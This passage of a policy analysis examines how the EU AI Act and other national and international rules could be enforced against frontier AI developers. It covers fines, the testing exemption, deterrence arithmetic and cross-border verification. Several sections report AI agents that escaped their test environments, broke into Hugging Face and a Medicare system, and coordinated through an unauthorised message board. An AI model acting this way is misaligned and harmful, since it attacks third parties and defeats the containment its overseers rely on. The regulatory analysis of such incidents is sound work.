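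The AI Office may monitor whether signatories follow the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. That probably helps a company that tried hard and fell short more than one that signed and did nothing. But following the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and there isn't one for these models yet.

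### Four months of enforcement

Until its new powers began on 2 August, the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. When OpenAI offered it access to the GPT-5.5 Cyber model, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* pointed out that European regulators could examine such models only if companies volunteered them. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials said on 31 July they were talking to both companies about the summer's hacking incidents.

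The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and that the Commission separately pursued companies that had published no summary of their training data. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin.

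In October, Euronews reported further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

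Four months is too soon to expect a fine. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings. The AI Office also has few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan, or about one for each company that received the August requests. The parliamentarian Brando Benifei told Soares that the office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

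The dates of the incidents could also help the companies. The break-in at Hugging Face and the first Anthropic incidents happened before 2 August, when the article on fines began to apply. The duties had already applied to new models for a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had the power to fine. That argument would not cover safeguards that were still inadequate in the autumn, or misleading answers to the requests.

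### Whether the act covers a model under test

The companies could also argue that they are covered by the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear what happens when a model that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment gets out.

One argument for a broad exemption is that the AI Act is product legislation. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it that way to Soares, saying it is built around ideas such as "placing on the market". If an experimental engine explodes on a carmaker's test bench, the rules on selling cars don't normally apply, and the police or a workplace inspector deals with the explosion. A break-in by a model under test could likewise fall under the laws on hacking and cybersecurity. Another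 argument is that a company should be able to tell from the text of a law what it can be punished for, and the text of the AI Act explicitly excludes testing.

The Commission reads the act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It also told MLex that even the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" around an agent that leaves its test environment and acts in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, wants the Commission to explain its reading soon. He says the act needs updating if the exemption does cover such incidents.

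Pistillo (2025) offers another reading in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum written at Apollo Research, arguing that a company can test a model outside the act's scope until it starts using the model internally. From then on the act applies, unless the company developed the model and uses it only for scientific research. A model that helps with AI experiments but also screens job applicants would therefore be covered. Pistillo acknowledges that the question remains open. One of the legal routes also poses a geographical difficulty, because it covers a company's own use of an AI system "in the Union", and much of OpenAI's internal use takes place in the United States.

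On this reading, the Hugging Face break-in looks like testing, while the Medicare break-in looks more like internal use, since that agent was researching medical spending. Even the Hugging Face case may not be fully exempt. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market would not cover OpenAI's use of it.

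The Commission probably has its best case where a developer later sells the model in Europe. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and reduce the risks from developing it, so the Commission could fine the provider for a poor risk assessment without deciding whether the test itself was exempt. People familiar with the planned investigations gave Bloomberg a similar account, according to Stanciuc. But this argument would not work for a model that a company keeps only for its own staff.

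Even if the act applies, the Commission must prove intent or negligence. OpenAI did not want its models to attack Hugging Face, but it could have been negligent if it knew that they might try and left them a way to do it. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such guidance would also make negligence easier to prove in future cases.

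### Penalties in America and Asia

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi and colleagues note. The table compares the maximum penalties in California and New York with those elsewhere.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
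| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |

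The American fines are small for companies of this size, and SB 53 does not let California inspect a model or order its withdrawal. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee large developers, which could help the state notice breaches.

Even a small developer could easily afford South Korea's fine, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, so the law relies mostly on companies obeying these orders. In China, the authorities' control over whether a service can operate matters more than the fine, because a suspension would stop the service's sales at once.

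### Attempts to override state law

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, but it could override the state laws, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

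A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court sets it aside. In August 2026 Faegre Drinker noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. The accord that companies signed at the White House in September did not create one.

Companies fairly complain about having to follow many different state laws. If fifty states each required a different safety report, staff would spend time on forms that they could spend on testing. But the states have mostly copied California so far, which limits the extra work. Overriding their laws without a federal replacement would leave the public protected only by the FTC's power to act against deception and by whatever the companies promise. Congress could avoid this by adopting California's duties nationally and adding a regulator with the power to inspect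 models.

### When a penalty deters

A purely financial calculation gives a simple test of whether a law deters a company:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that an authority catches and fines the company, F is the size of the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. This is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The table sets G at $15 million, the gain from skipping a safety test in the earlier example of two competing developers.

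| | AI Act | SB 53, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| Largest gain that the fine outweighs if the chance of a fine is 10% | $150 million | $100,000 |
| Chance of a fine needed to deter a $15 million breach | More than 1% | Impossible, since even a certain fine is too small |

California could deter the same breach by proving many violations. If the company had a 10% chance of being caught, it would have to expect fines for more than 150 violations. A delay of about five months in filing a required report would be enough if a court treated each day as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

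The European figures also overstate the likely penalty, because actual fines rarely reach the maximum. If the Commission imposes a tenth of it, $150 million, and the chance of a fine is 10%, the expected cost is $15 million, which only equals the gain from skipping the test. If the fine arrives two years later and the company can earn 10% a year on the money, $150 million is worth about $124 million today. The expected cost then falls to $12.4 million, which is less than the gain.

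A company can gain far more from some breaches than from skipping a single test. If dropping a month of safety work let it launch before a rival and make an extra $2 billion in profit, a $1.5 billion fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain.

The power to take a model off the market may therefore matter more than the fine. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, each month without European sales would cost it about $830 million, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine. The Commission would be reluctant to order a withdrawal, because hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would suffer too. A restriction on new customers, or on the most dangerous functions, would be easier to justify and therefore a more believable threat.

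In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the fine. Raising the chance of being caught is often easier, because it takes more inspectors and better records, while a very large fine has to be upheld on appeal. The formula leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the fact that many employees want to obey the law. These make companies more careful than the formula predicts, particularly in California, where the fine alone is too small to explain why a large developer would comply.

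### Ageing rules, small firms and foreign developers

The dispute over testing shows how quickly an AI law can become outdated. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and two years later its lawyers were arguing about models that left their test environments on their own. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the risks from a model change significantly, and the Code is easier to revise than the act. But only the EU's legislators can rewrite the exemption. They can do so fairly quickly when they want to, since the first major amendment to the act took effect in the summer of 2026.

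Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A compliance cost of €2 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company with sales of €20 million and 0.004% for one with sales of €50 billion. The EU's fines can also weigh more on small companies. The €15 million maximum is more than 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and three-quarters of a year's sales for the company with €20 million. The act requires fines to be proportionate, which should prevent the worst outcomes, and the costly testing duties apply mainly to models that few small companies could afford to train. A lower ceiling for small firms would still be fairer than relying on the Commission's restraint.

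Companies can also comply by publishing documents that contain little information. The number of training-data summaries is growing under the threat of fines, but most have received mediocre grades. Uuk, quoted by Soares, calls the Commission's requests for information necessary but not enough to enforce the act. The Commission has better tools, since it can compare a company's claims with the model itself and fine the company for misleading answers. If it never uses them, companies will learn that they can publish vague documents without being punished.

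The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The EU's new powers may have helped secure this access, but talks over Mythos had been going on since spring, and OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to an earlier model. Cooperation from companies that want European customers is therefore weak evidence of what the EU could get from a company that doesn't want them.

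Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. That is hard to reconcile with Article 93, which expressly lets the Commission request such a restriction. He makes a much stronger point when he says that a restriction might not matter if the model remains available on the internet. A Chinese or American developer with no European business could publish a model's weights, and Europeans could still download copies from servers abroad. The Commission could fine the developer, but it would need another government's help to collect the money if the developer had no assets in Europe.

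## Ways to make an international obligation bind

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If Norway and Kenya agreed that developers must test every frontier model, an American company could ignore the agreement until one of the two passed a law, kept untested models off its market, or required the test in its hospitals' contracts. A contract is probably the quickest option, since a health ministry can often change its purchasing terms without going to parliament. But a contract protects only the buyer, and a developer with plenty of other customers can decline to bid.

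### A treaty that states turn into law

A treaty normally affects a company only after a government signs it, the country ratifies it, the legislature adopts or adapts a law, and an authority enforces that law. The developer then complies for the same reasons it obeys any other national law. The process can stall at any step, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has mostly stalled at ratification.

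By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the 15 signatories that are Council of Europe member states. It would take effect on 1 May 2027 if the last of the four came on 31 January. The Council of Europe counts all the G7 members as signatories, though France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but its current government rejects global governance of AI.

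The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state decides how to apply it to other companies. Norway declared in a single sentence that it would apply the obligations to those companies, but named no law or authority. The EU relies on the AI Act for this, so its ratification gave a developer in San Francisco no obvious new duty.

The convention also does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt national security work. It excludes research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer whose model broke into a server during a test could therefore argue that the convention did not apply, and could make the same argument about the AI Act.

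States that join must report their actions to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine a state that did nothing. A stricter treaty could give states a duty that can be checked. For example, each state would have 18 months to turn the agreed rules on testing, disclosure and incidents into law, and to name an authority with at least 30 technical staff. Every March it would publish the number of inspections, rejected files and fines. If it missed the deadline, the other states would stop accepting its approvals of models, and its developers would have to go through a separate review in each country. The developers would then have a reason to press their own government to act.

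### Shared technical standards

An international technical standard binds nobody until a law refers to it. For example, engineers from a dozen countries might agree on how to measure whether a model helps novices with the steps of a biological attack, including how many novices to recruit and how long to give them. A law can presume that a company following the standard has complied, as EU law does with formal European standards. Most companies would then follow it, because defending their own method in every country would cost more. The engineers can revise the standard without reopening a treaty.

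Leading developers say they want common standards, and one set of tests would save their companies work. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Altman asked for standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

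International standards often take about three years to write, and by then several generations of models have come out. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and they can steer the work towards tests that their models already pass. World trade rules encourage governments to use international standards, but the main rules cover goods, and an online chatbot is probably a service.

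A country may also refuse a standard it thinks a rival controls. Around the start of September, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

### Access to a large market

A government can also keep a model off its market until the developer complies. This doesn't require the agreement of the developer's home country, so it is the most practical route while the United States opposes a global regulator.

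Whether a country can impose a testing duty depends heavily on the size of its market. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and the duty would cost it $300 million. A country that accounts for $250 million of that revenue cannot impose the duty alone, because the developer would do better to leave. If thirty such countries impose the same duty and accept the same test, leaving them all would cost the developer $7.5 billion in sales. Small countries therefore gain the most from acting together.

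A country cannot use market access to regulate a model that a company uses only internally, unless it makes following the rules for such models a condition of selling anything there. Market access also gives it little control over downloadable weights. Developers can withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Customers then lose a useful tool and may blame their own government.

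The developer's home country may retaliate too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a US executive order on AI exports that aims to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. A country that buys its chips, cloud services and models as one American package would find it harder to insist on a different test.

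### Peer review of governments

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no direct power over any bank. It publishes 40 recommendations for governments. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit it, and interview officials and banks. They grade the country on each recommendation and on how well its system works in practice, and the task force publishes the report. If a country has serious failings, the task force can put it on a public "grey list", and foreign banks may then check payments to and from that country more closely. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The risk of losing that capital gives the government a strong reason to tighten its rules, which its banks then have to obey.

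Reviewers of AI rules could ask whether a country has a testing law, how many qualified inspectors it employs, and whether those inspectors have ever rejected a company's file. The reviewers would not need access to any model, so a government could take part without letting foreigners inspect its companies.

The pressure would be weaker than in banking, because a bank needs foreign banks to move money, while a leading AI developer does not need foreign developers. If reviewers put the United States on a grey list, customers everywhere would still want American models. Other governments would have to attach consequences to the listing, such as extra tests for models from listed countries, and they would need a large market for those consequences to matter. The task force's full reviews are also years apart, so an AI version would need a shorter review every year.

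### The proposals on the table

Governments and the UN have put forward several bodies and agreements. None would have direct power over a developer as things stand.

| Proposal | Who backs it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| An international AI institution | Leaders who signed the Call for Control, who agreed only to explore it | Set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |
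| The Manchester Compact | The UK, for its G20 presidency in 2027 | Commit states to human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly, which created it in 2025 | Assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits |
| The UN's global dialogue on AI governance | The UN General Assembly | Let governments exchange views |
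| The international network of AI testing institutes | Its member governments; the Paris signatories recognise its role | Make test methods and results easier to compare |
| The World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 37 other founding members | Build partnerships and help poorer countries develop AI skills |

The UK has said the most about its plans. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks, according to a transcript that Liam Byrne, one of those MPs, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions and asked whether the companies would accept such principles.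 Burnham replied that people in the industry had called for intervention. That is encouraging, but a company that wants intervention in general may still object to an inspector reading its files.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting would let ministers match the law to whatever the G20 agrees. But the agreement would not bind British developers until parliament acted, and other countries have no British law to copy in the meantime.

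The G20 works by consensus, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the UK needs the support of both the United States and China. But in September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 members backed existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, though they still disagreed about oversight and safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). In *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), released at the same time, the US Commerce Department asks signatories to invest in training workers "on a voluntary basis" and includes no safety duties. The leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia, all G20 members, signed the Call for Control less than three weeks later. The two positions are compatible, since the Call only proposed to explore a new institution, but they suggest that some governments will sign whatever text a meeting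 produces.

In September the UN's scientific panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neutral accounts like this help countries that have no experts of their own. The global dialogue is looser, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes its first meeting as a chance for delegates to express their views.

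The testing network began in 2024 with ten national and regional bodies, including those of the United States, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The Paris Declaration, in the copy on Government.nl, says the network can help make test results comparable and accessible across regions. The network has no independent access to models, so it depends on the access each member can obtain at home.

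### What governments say they want

The United States has rejected global governance of AI in similar terms all year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi in February that AI could not thrive under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). Kratsios said the next day that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). The White House has nevertheless asked American companies to hire auditors and report incidents. It seems to object mainly to foreign supervision, which leaves room for countries to adopt matching national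 rules.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said China would use the UN to consult other countries on major questions (China Daily, 2026). China is also building its own organisation, which President Xi Jinping announced in July (*Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). In November China became the first of the 38 founders to approve the agreement that establishes it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

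China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But a Chinese planning official said in November that each country should develop AI to suit its own culture and needs (*China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit*, 2026). A country could use that principle to refuse a common test. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls.

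The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules, by passing the AI Act and ratifying the convention. Shang and Tan report that, at the Security Council, France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global system of AI governance.

Countries without large developers mostly want rules and a share of the expertise. The leaders of Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, among others, signed the Call, which asks for trusted evaluation in every region. India has more AI companies than most of these countries but has made similar demands. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency at the 2025 G20 summit.

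The Dutch government's AI plan of November 2026 shows how hard it can be for a smaller country to act on such views. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government wants to work with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and is considering a safety institute modelled on the British one. The government has also joined an American-led partnership on chips and computing power, and a government that relies on American chips has a reason to hesitate before barring an American model.

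The Center on International Cooperation refers to a narrower deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Two rivals can both gain from a warning that a model has escaped, even if neither would let the other inspect its laboratories.

### What can be checked across borders

The duties discussed so far differ in how much a foreign government could verify.

| Duty | What public documents show | What requires access to the company | Where national security gets in the way |
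|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Whether the system card has a result for each listed test | Whether the results are genuine and the testers tried hard enough | Details of weapons tests, and models built for armed forces |
| Outside evaluation | Who the evaluator was, and what the company refused | Whether the evaluator saw what it needed | Foreign evaluators at a military supplier |
| Training data | Whether the summary is on time and complete | Whether it matches the data | Data supplied by a government |
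| Permission to collect web pages | The crawler's name, which site owners can compare with their own logs | The saved robots.txt files and other notices | Rarely |
| Incident reporting | Whether a published incident has an explanation | Whether the logs contain incidents that the company hid | Security holes that remain open, and attacks on secret systems |
| Training computation | The company's own estimate | The data centre's records | The size and location of government computing |
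| Shutdown | Only the company's promise | A drill with an observer present | Copies that armed forces run |

A treaty could most easily start with the first column, because an official in Nairobi can check most of it from a desk, without permission from Washington or Beijing.

On-site inspections of a company require the consent of the country where it operates. A foreign authority can ask for remote access to a model as a condition of selling it, but it cannot enter an office in San Francisco without US consent. Inspectors could keep visits short by checking a random sample of records. If 5% of a company's test records were false, an inspector who picked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only one record in 10,000 were false, the chance would be about 0.6%. Sampling can detect widespread falsification but will usually miss an isolated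 false record.

Arms control offers a method for inspecting sensitive sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a challenge inspection may cover displays and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in other ways. For AI, the host country's testing institute could test a secret model while a foreign institute supplied some of the questions and received only the scores. The two institutes would first run the same test on a model anyone can download. Matching scores would give the foreign institute some reason to trust the host's procedure, although the host could still cheat when testing the secret model.

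A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of each confidential report on the day it files the report. An inspector who later read the report could recompute the fingerprint and tell whether anyone had changed the text. A matching fingerprint would not prove that the report was true when the company wrote it.

All these checks rely on the host state's cooperation. If a state trained a military model in secret, other countries would have to look for signs such as large chip purchases and unusual power use, and those signs get weaker as training takes less computation.
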